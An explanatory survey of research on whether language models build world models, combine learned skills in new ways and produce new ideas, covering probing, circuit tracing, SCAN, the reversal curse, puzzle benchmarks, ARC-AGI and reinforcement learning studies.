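### Places and dates in a large language model

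Othello-GPT and the robot model each learned from artificial data about a single domain. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, represents where places are. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

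The probe's score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On places it had not been trained on, the probe scored 0.911 with the largest model. It did much worse on locations within New York City, many of which are obscure, scoring 0.359. A similar probe predicted when historical figures had died, with a score of 0.835. More complicated probes did hardly any better.

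Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce a map even if the model represents only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates during training and put every French town in the middle of France. To test for this, they trained probes without any places from one country, then used the probes to locate that country's places.

For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark calculated the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give 50%. The average for the largest model was 7.1% when the probe's training data included the country and 16.4% when it did not. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction relative to others, but not in exactly the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own map, and note that the model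 may instead represent larger regions that cross national borders.

The researchers also intervened on a single unit in the smallest model. The unit's activity rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model a famous title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", changing this unit's activity was enough to change the decade the model predicted. The model therefore uses at least some of its information about dates.

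These results are similar to the circle of months, since earlier researchers had recovered the rough positions of a few hundred cities from word counts alone. A city's location is also a lasting fact that the model can store during training, whereas to follow the story about Ann's letter, a model must build a record of something it has read about only once.

### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers use probes to look for information they have chosen in advance. With circuit tracing, they instead try to follow the steps by which a model reaches a particular answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

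It works in four steps:

1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the small networks inside each layer of the model. It is made of millions of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time, so that many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
3. They group related features and draw the main connections as a diagram.
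4. They intervene on the original model to check whether the diagram predicts its behaviour.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". A diagram of the model's features showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a connection from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas.

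The researchers then replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin", this change should not have produced the capital of California. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model used an intermediate step that it did not write down. The direct connection suggests that it also relied on a stored association.

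Anthropic's researchers used the same method to find evidence of planned rhymes, but they say it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it does not explain why attention heads give more weight to some tokens than others. The diagrams describe the imitation network, an imperfect copy of the original model, so the interventions on the original are the most important evidence.

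### Concepts that a model is ready to name

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a broader study that Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for a division in language models similar to the one that global workspace theory describes in the brain. This theory from neuroscience holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious and that a small part becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it widely. The study takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

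Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction inside the model for each word in the vocabulary. If a small change to the vector in one layer makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later, that change belongs to "spider". The effect may depend on the particular text, so the researchers average it over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the vector for token t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the final vector for the same token or a later one. The matrix J describes how changes to the first usually affect the second. The lens then turns any vector h into a list of words with scores:

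lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the vector and W is the table that the model normally uses to turn its final vectors into word scores.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model wrote the numbers, the lens gave high scores to "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. These words describe progress through the count, which is some evidence that the model keeps a record of the current situation. In other examples, the lens returned words for a bug in a piece of code and for the function of a protein that appeared in the prompt only as a sequence of letters.

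A list of words like this needs the same caution as a probe, because the lens returns words for any vector and people easily find some that seem to fit. The researchers therefore also changed the vectors, either by swapping the amounts of two words' directions while leaving the rest unchanged or by suppressing the directions altogether. With the directions suppressed, the model still wrote fluently, analysed its input and drew many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning.

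If a model can write fluently without these representations, fluent text is poor evidence that a model is using them, as critics of language models have long argued. But the same experiment indicates that harder reasoning depends on them. The model could still draw inferences after the suppression, so what remains need not be mere word statistics.

The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Anthropic studied its own model, whose parameters are not public. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, repeats a small example with an open model, but that is far from an independent test of the main claims.

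### A model of Manhattan with impossible streets

A network can represent parts of a situation correctly without representing the whole coherently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* why the usual test, which checks whether each predicted step is legal, can miss this incoherence.

In their example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A move is legal as long as the column is not full. Columns rarely fill up before the end of the game, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions and almost pass the test.

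They propose two stricter requirements. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, the model should identify continuations that are possible after one but not the other, even if the difference appears only many steps later. For example, the streets a driver can take from a junction should not depend on how she reached it, and she should not confuse two similar junctions.

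Researchers trained transformers on directions, such as "north" and "east", for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The real street network has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two junctions. Probes could also read the taxi's current location from the models' internal activity.

The models did much worse on the stricter requirements. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models' route planning also broke down when they faced detours, although someone with an accurate map can find a new route from wherever a detour leaves her.

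The models' vectors contained the taxi's location even though their map was wrong, so a probe that finds the location does not show that a model has an accurate map. A world model of the city must also include where each street leads. Still, the models had learned a good deal that word-by-word copying would not explain, including short routes between many pairs of junctions, although this useful knowledge did not fit together into one map.

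### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Planetary motion gives a similar contrast between good predictions and a general model. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century and could predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

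Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits in many solar systems. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in new solar systems. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. They reasoned that if the network already represented the quantities in Newton's law, it should learn this task quickly and perform it correctly elsewhere.

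Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted these predictions, and the result did not resemble Newton's law. They also found different formulas for different groups of solar systems. This suggests that the network had learned several rules of thumb for particular cases.

The researchers applied a more general version of this test to Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples and looked at how it labelled the rest. If m(x) is the label the network predicts after a sequence of moves x, they measured

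respect for states = P(m(x) = m(x′)), when x and x′ lead to the same board

distinction of states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), when x and x′ lead to different boards

A network that generalises from the board should score highly on both. The tested networks tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves, even if the discs were in different places. This fits their training, which rewarded them only for predicting moves. The result is also compatible with the earlier interventions, because a network can use a record of the discs to find legal moves and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it has to learn something new.

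One reply to the orbit experiment is that its standard is too high. Kepler had no law of gravity either, but his discovery that planets move in ellipses was more than a list of past positions. A network trained only to predict positions has little need to represent forces, so it may have learned some of what Kepler knew without learning Newton's law of gravity. The experiment is still evidence that accurate prediction does not automatically lead to the deeper explanation.

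Another reply is that these networks were small and learned only one task. A large language model is trained on guidebooks, news reports and novels that describe the same city, and a single representation of that city could help it predict all of them. Its training text also includes Newton's law. These differences are a good reason not to assume that large models have the same faults, but they are equally a reason not to assume that the positive results carry over, because Othello-GPT and the robot model were small and specialised too. The idea that varied text produces coherent models of the world also remains a hypothesis. Vafa and colleagues' results give it some indirect support, since networks that did better on their test also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the underlying situation.

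### Structures that a model forms but hardly uses

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested larger, general-purpose models on situations introduced only in the prompt. They arranged unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", on a grid and generated a list by repeatedly moving from one word to a randomly chosen neighbour. The prompt contained only this list. Core Francisco Park and colleagues had earlier found that as such a list gets longer, a model's vectors for the words gradually take on the shape of the grid, so that neighbouring words end up with similar vectors, whatever the words normally mean.

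Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B, all of which have public parameters. They then tested whether the models could use the grid. When a model had to continue the list directly, it reliably chose a word adjacent on the grid to the last one. An induction head could do this without a representation of the grid. When the list was in the user's message and the model had to begin its reply with the next word, it often failed, although its vectors reflected the grid just as well.

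In a harder task, the prompt gave examples of a rule after the walk, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it. A 4 × 4 grid has only eight such pairs. The prompt showed six of them and asked for the missing half of another. The models' accuracy was about 40% at best, which is not much better than guessing by elimination. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses one more, so someone who ignored the grid and guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

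The models usually applied the rule much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, and some then scored above 75%. Difficulty with the rule therefore explains only part of the failure. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less accurately in the section with the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representation is largely "inert", meaning it is readable but has little effect on the new task.

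GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, were given the same task and can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when they received the coordinates, and most of the four did well at naming a neighbouring word. Newer models may do better, and few people could reconstruct a grid from a thousand words without pencil and paper. The task is still useful because the words' ordinary meanings don't help, so a model cannot rely on associations it learned during training.

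### What kind of world model this is

Othello-GPT's record of the board meets Shea's condition that a correspondence with the world must help explain a system's success. The record matches the real board, changing it changes the network's moves accordingly, and the network needs the information to make legal moves. A network trained only to predict the next token can therefore build and use a record of something its training text never shows directly.

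For large language models, the interventions support a narrower conclusion. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a representation of Texas when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Llama 2 uses a representation of dates when it completes a sentence about a famous work. If such representations count as parts of a model of the world, Bender and colleagues' statement that a language model's text is not grounded in any such model is too strong. But neither intervention involves a situation that unfolds over a long text. Lepori and colleagues also show that a model can form a structure from its prompt and still be unable to use that structure for a simple new task.

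People's knowledge of the world is patchy too. A commuter may know the way to work and to the station without knowing how the two routes connect, and she may get lost if her usual street is closed. We would still say that she knows part of the city. A model that fails on a detour may likewise represent many streets correctly. The Manhattan and orbit experiments show that we cannot infer a complete and consistent world model from accurate predictions or a successful probe.

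## Can language models combine what they know in ways they have not seen?

Transformers that gave good directions around Manhattan performed badly when a detour forced them to combine familiar streets into an unfamiliar route. Researchers test for the same weakness in language by giving a model familiar words, facts or operations in a combination absent from its training data. Handling such combinations correctly is called compositional generalisation.

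*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) gives the example of a new verb, "to dax". Once a person learns what it means, she also understands "dax twice", because she has a rule for "twice" that applies to any verb. A program that only stores the meanings of phrases such as "run twice" and "walk twice" has no entry for "dax twice". Testing a model on new combinations therefore helps show whether it uses rules or stored fragments, as long as the experimenters know what its training data contained.

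### A new verb in a familiar phrase

Lake and Baroni built a small artificial language called SCAN, in which commands translate into sequences of actions. Two of its rules are

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

translate(x and y) = translate(x) translate(y)

Suppose a learner has worked out these rules from commands about running and walking, and has seen "jump" only on its own, with the answer JUMP. It can then translate a command it has never seen:

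translate(jump twice and run) = translate(jump twice) translate(run) = JUMP JUMP RUN

The researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Trained on a random 80% of the 20,910 commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. The researchers then removed every command that combined "jump" with other words from the training data, and the best network translated only 1.2% of those commands correctly.

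In the same test with "turn left", the best score was 90.3%. The action for a left turn also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the training data included it in combination with other actions, while JUMP appeared only alone. Inside the network, the vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but "jump" had no close neighbours.

Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The network's ability lay somewhere between knowing the rule, which would have made the extra examples unnecessary, and only storing phrases, which could not have produced such high accuracy from 32 examples.

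Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" test may be too hard, since nothing in the data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Ordinary text gives a language model plenty of evidence that it is. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues also found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well at the reverse task of recovering commands from actions.

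According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), later methods achieved near-perfect scores on SCAN, but many needed extra training data or special designs that nobody had shown to work beyond such tests. Ordinary transformers had similar trouble with COGS, a benchmark in which models convert English sentences into logical form. In one COGS test, "hedgehog" is always the subject of a sentence in the training data, according to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026). *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) cites scores of 96–99% on familiar kinds of COGS sentence and 16–35% on new combinations.

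*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) helps explain why models succeed only partly at combining concepts in new ways. The paper trained models on between 4% and 80% of the SCAN commands and measured how much their vectors for different concepts interfered with each other. Models trained on fewer commands did worse on new ones, and within a model, more interference meant more errors. A model may therefore combine one pair of concepts correctly but fail on another because the vectors for the second pair interfere more.

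### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied longer chains of operations. They represented each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate result is a point, with arrows from the numbers it depends on. For 7 × 49, the steps are:

1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28.
3. 28 + 6 = 34.
4. Put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

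The solution to 7 × 149 contains the first three steps of 7 × 49. A model trained on 7 × 149 could therefore do much of 7 × 49 by matching this part of the computation graph, without having a general method of multiplication.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the working. When it solved a new problem correctly, the pieces of the calculation had appeared in training more often than when it got one wrong. This is a correlation, and pieces that recur often may also be easier. But for products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the working, so the written steps cannot have produced those answers.

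The researchers also argued that errors must build up. If a model gets each of n steps wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake, then

P(correct answer) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error and any error makes the final answer wrong, a 100-step calculation comes out right about 37% of the time. This estimate does not apply to a model that checks its work and corrects mistakes.

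In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Newer models do far better when they can write out their reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5's multiplication score rose from 14.2% with minimal reasoning to 97.8% with maximal reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 20.6% to 42.2%. For GPT-5 at least, the difficulty is mostly in combining many steps before writing anything down, and the model can avoid it by writing out the intermediate steps.

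*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the difficulty to training. A digit in the middle of a product depends on many digits far apart in the text, and ordinary training does not teach the network these links. A network of the same kind learned them through implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them. The layout of the problem also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) arranged it on a two-dimensional grid, where each step involves only neighbouring cells, and needed a network of only 321 parameters.

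Size also changes how models multiply. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared models of up to 72 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. The small models did clearly better on multiplications that appear in a text corpus than on ones that don't, but this gap shrank as the models grew. The larger models' wrong answers were more often off by a multiple of ten, as can happen when a person makes a mistake in long multiplication. These patterns are indirect evidence that larger models rely less on stored answers and more on a procedure.

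### Facts that work in only one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often cannot reverse facts they learned in training.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training facts put the name first instead, and the model was then asked a question containing the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

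The training objective explains much of this. Training a model on "A is B" makes B more probable after A. Learning to predict A from B would not reduce the loss, because A comes before B in the text.

The problem disappears when the prompt contains "A is B". The model can then readily answer a question about B, because attention can retrieve A from the text. The model can therefore reverse facts, but learning a fact in training does not by itself make that fact available for reversal. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* offers causal evidence that models rely on internal structure when they make inferences from a prompt. Inference became much worse when the researchers removed a set of directions shared across prompts, and performance recovered when they corrupted the input and then restored those directions.

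Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know how often the names appeared in each order in GPT-4's training text.

Not all language models have the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance by also training models on text in reverse order, while keeping names intact. People also find some things hard to recall in reverse, such as the alphabet, but they rarely have this trouble with a simple statement of identity.

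### Too many combinations to have seen

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used a counting argument to show that GPT-4 can produce combinations of skills and topics absent from its training text. They chose 101 language skills, such as metaphor, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. A model had to use k randomly chosen skills in a short text about a random topic. Asked to write about duelling using four skills, including everyday physics, GPT-4 called a duellist's victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

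In the strictest version, the researchers removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of combinations of five skills and 8% of combinations of six. The average number of training passages that contain a given combination is at most

p_sᵏ × p_t × L

where p_s is the average frequency of a skill, p_t that of a topic, and L the number of sentences in the training text. Yu and colleagues estimated upper limits of 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion. For five skills, the result is about 0.07, so at most 7% of the combinations could have appeared. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on every one of those, the other 5 of its 12 percentage points, or about 40% of its successes, would be new combinations. For six skills, the limit is about 0.1%, so nearly all its successes would be new.

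The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers verified only for pairs. They also estimated the frequencies from a public collection of text, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. If that data contained ten times as many sentences, the limit for five skills would rise to about 70% and the argument would fail. The limit for six skills would rise to only 1%, still well below GPT-4's 8%. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and the scores count the best of three attempts.

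Bender's claim that models remix their training text already allows for new combinations, although Yu and colleagues describe the result as going beyond a stochastic parrot. The rules of the test are more informative because they limited a text with k skills to k − 1 sentences, so a model could not simply string together one stored sentence per skill. At least one sentence had to show two skills and still make sense.

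### Knowing a rule and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a language model may be unable to use a concept even if it can define it and answer a few questions about it. Teachers often assume that a student who can do these things can also use the concept. Tests made for people work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A model might pass the same test and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would.

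One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when their definition was right, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write an example or edit one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

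This shows that a good definition is poor evidence that a model can apply a concept, but not that the model has only stored the definition. Rhyme is an especially hard case because tokens represent spelling, and sound only indirectly. A student may also define irony correctly and then give an example that is just bad luck. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so error rates may well be lower now.

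Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, tested whether a model can chain operations it has learned separately. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ten grammatical operations, each with its own label, and on some pairs of operations. One pair turns "The artist applied the makeup for the photoshoot" into the passive and then into a question, "Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?" A model that has learned to combine operation A with B, and B with C, should also be able to combine A with C.

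The model performed single operations correctly 96.4% of the time. When given the intermediate sentence, it completed 82.7% of examples with pairs of operations it had trained on, but only 4.9% of examples with new pairs. This drop is much better evidence of difficulty with new combinations than the results without the intermediate sentence. In that condition, the model scored zero on both new and familiar pairs, so its failure on the new ones reveals little about whether novelty was the problem.

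Probes could distinguish the operations almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, so the model represented them as distinct but could not combine them freely. The study used one fairly small model, about 500 examples for each trained pair, and only two new pairs. It tested operations that the model had just learned under arbitrary labels. Asking a model in plain English to write a passive question would be easier, since ordinary text contains many such questions.

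### Long puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer. The researchers used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes

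2ᴺ − 1 moves

which is 7 moves for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed almost completely on the hardest. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

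Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test required models to write out every move, and that some stopped because the list was too long. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could solve the puzzle with 15 discs. Another puzzle involved getting pairs of people across a river. Some of the larger versions had no solution, but the study still counted the models' answers to them as failures.

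Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, also from 2025. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. But they made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi with about eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, so the length limit does not explain every failure.

Scores can also collapse suddenly even if a model still knows the procedure. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 255 moves without error about 77% of the time, 1,023 moves about 36% of the time and 32,767 moves practically never. A person who knows the rule would also make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves. The original scores therefore measure two abilities together, finding a procedure and carrying it out accurately. Lawsen's request for a program separates them better.

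### ARC-AGI and the software around a model

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each task in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from task to task, but all draw on simple ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%.

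ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

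The difference came from the harness, the software that turns a language model into an agent (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The foundation uses the lower score, from its standard harness, to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context, which affects which earlier discoveries the model can still use in a long game.

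Managing context well does not supply the rules of an unfamiliar game, so the model and harness together must have worked them out. But the 37-point gap shows that the score does not measure the model alone. The score also does not show how the system solves the games. The model could form a general hypothesis and test it, or recognise a game as a variation on many similar ones from its training. *COGITAO* (2025) points out that researchers cannot evaluate leading models against a known set of training examples, because companies do not disclose enough about the data. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but not from training on similar games.

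### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Much of the recent improvement in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training could teach a model to combine skills in new ways, or it could only make the model more likely to use methods it already had.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a clear case of selection. The researchers pretrained models on multiplication problems, only some of which (for example, 10%) included the working. When a model always chose its most probable token, it gave short answers and was almost never right. When it sampled at random, it wrote out the working about 10% of the time, and those answers were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from nearly zero to 100%. The model could already multiply before reinforcement learning,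 though the two accuracy figures alone might suggest that it learned to do so during that training.

Yang Yue and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models in a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

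1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but worse when each had many. Reinforcement learning made good answers more likely but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

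Lifan Yuan and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also from 2025. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, so that the functions could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data, and taught the model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The trained model could solve problems with more functions nested inside each other than it had practised. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor training the model to imitate correct solutions to the nested problems had this effect.

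These results are compatible, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. If a task rewards combining what the model knows, and the model occasionally succeeds, it can learn to do so more reliably and then go further. If the model already has a complete method, the same training only makes it use that method more often.

*OMEGA*, a 2025 study by Yiyou Sun and colleagues, suggests where this kind of learning becomes difficult. They generated mathematics problems to test three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory problems are harder versions of familiar ones, such as counting the rectangles in a figure with more sides. Compositional problems require a model to combine skills it learned separately. Transformative problems require a new strategy because the familiar method no longer works well. After reinforcement learning, Qwen models improved clearly on exploratory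 problems, much less on compositional ones and hardly at all on transformative ones. The study tested particular open models with limited training, so it does not establish the limits of larger systems.

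## Can language models produce new ideas?

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Many people accept that a language model writes new sentences but argue, much as Lovelace did, that any good idea in its output must have been put in the training text by somebody.

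### What counts as new

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He doubted that people would pass her test, since nobody can be sure that their own original work did not grow from something a teacher told them. He also considered a weaker objection, that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines surprised him frequently. He thought this objection assumed that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Chess is a counterexample, because many people know the rules but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

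In her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden required a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable. Surprise alone is a poor test, because a program that prints random words is surprising too. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A pupil who works out one of Euclid's proofs for herself has an idea that is new to her. It is hard to show that a language model has worked out a proof in this way, because the proof may be in its training text.

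Boden described three kinds of creativity. Combination joins familiar ideas that people had kept apart, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Exploration works within an accepted set of rules, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. Transformation changes the rules, as when nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at geometries that his system had excluded. That was a much larger step than the "transformative" mathematics problems in *OMEGA* required.

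According to Boden, an idea can be new even if all its parts are old. But combining old parts is easy, and even the bigram model does it. Picking out the few combinations worth having is much harder, so credit for a discovery depends partly on whether the model or a person picked them. It also depends on whether the model found a result that already existed, combined known methods in a new way, or originated a concept, method or question that people lacked.

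### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that language models are better at passing on discoveries than at making them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who has written with her on the subject, explains the view in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, published in Programmable Mutter. Gopnik and her colleagues compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. People find out how the world works by acting on it and seeing what happens. A language model has only a compressed record of what people wrote down afterwards, so it is poorly equipped to work out the structure of a new or changing situation.

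Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested part of this in 2023. They described problems in which the usual tool was missing and offered three other objects. For drawing a circle without a compass, the objects were a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot helps, because one can trace around its base. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 96%. GPT-4, the best language model tested, did so about 76% of the time, and the other models scored below 60%. When asked which object went best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as the adults.

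The result fits the idea that models rely more on association than people do. But a model relying on association alone would have kept choosing the ruler, and GPT-4 chose the useful object far more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. Its success is also hard to interpret, since people have written about tracing around cups and plates. The experiment therefore showed that the models of 2023 were worse than small children at this kind of improvisation, but it did not show that they were incapable of innovation.

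Farrell accepts that language models can combine the formulas and conventions people have built up, and that this may be very useful. Gopnik's distinctive claim is that models lack the direct feedback from experiment that lets people discard a bad idea and try another. This is true of pretraining on text, but agents that run programs get feedback, and so do models that train on problems with checkable answers. Mathematics suits such models well because a computer can check a proof without contact with the physical world. If feedback is what matters, models should make discoveries in mathematics sooner than in laboratory science.

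### Research proposals before and after the work

One way to test whether a language model's ideas are new is to have experts judge them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write and review research proposals. Si's team gave people and the model the same topics. The reviewers did not know which proposals came from the model, and the team edited all of them into a similar style so that the prose would not reveal this.

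For each topic, the model looked up related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas. The larger system it was part of then removed duplicates, expanded the remaining ideas and ranked them in a tournament. Reviewers gave the model's proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human proposals 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They judged the model's proposals slightly less feasible.

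Most of the human writers came up with their ideas specifically for the study and did not submit their best ones. Only about 200 of the model's 4,000 ideas were distinct. A proposal can look original to a reviewer who never sees the others. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares whole collections of ideas from models with those in published papers.

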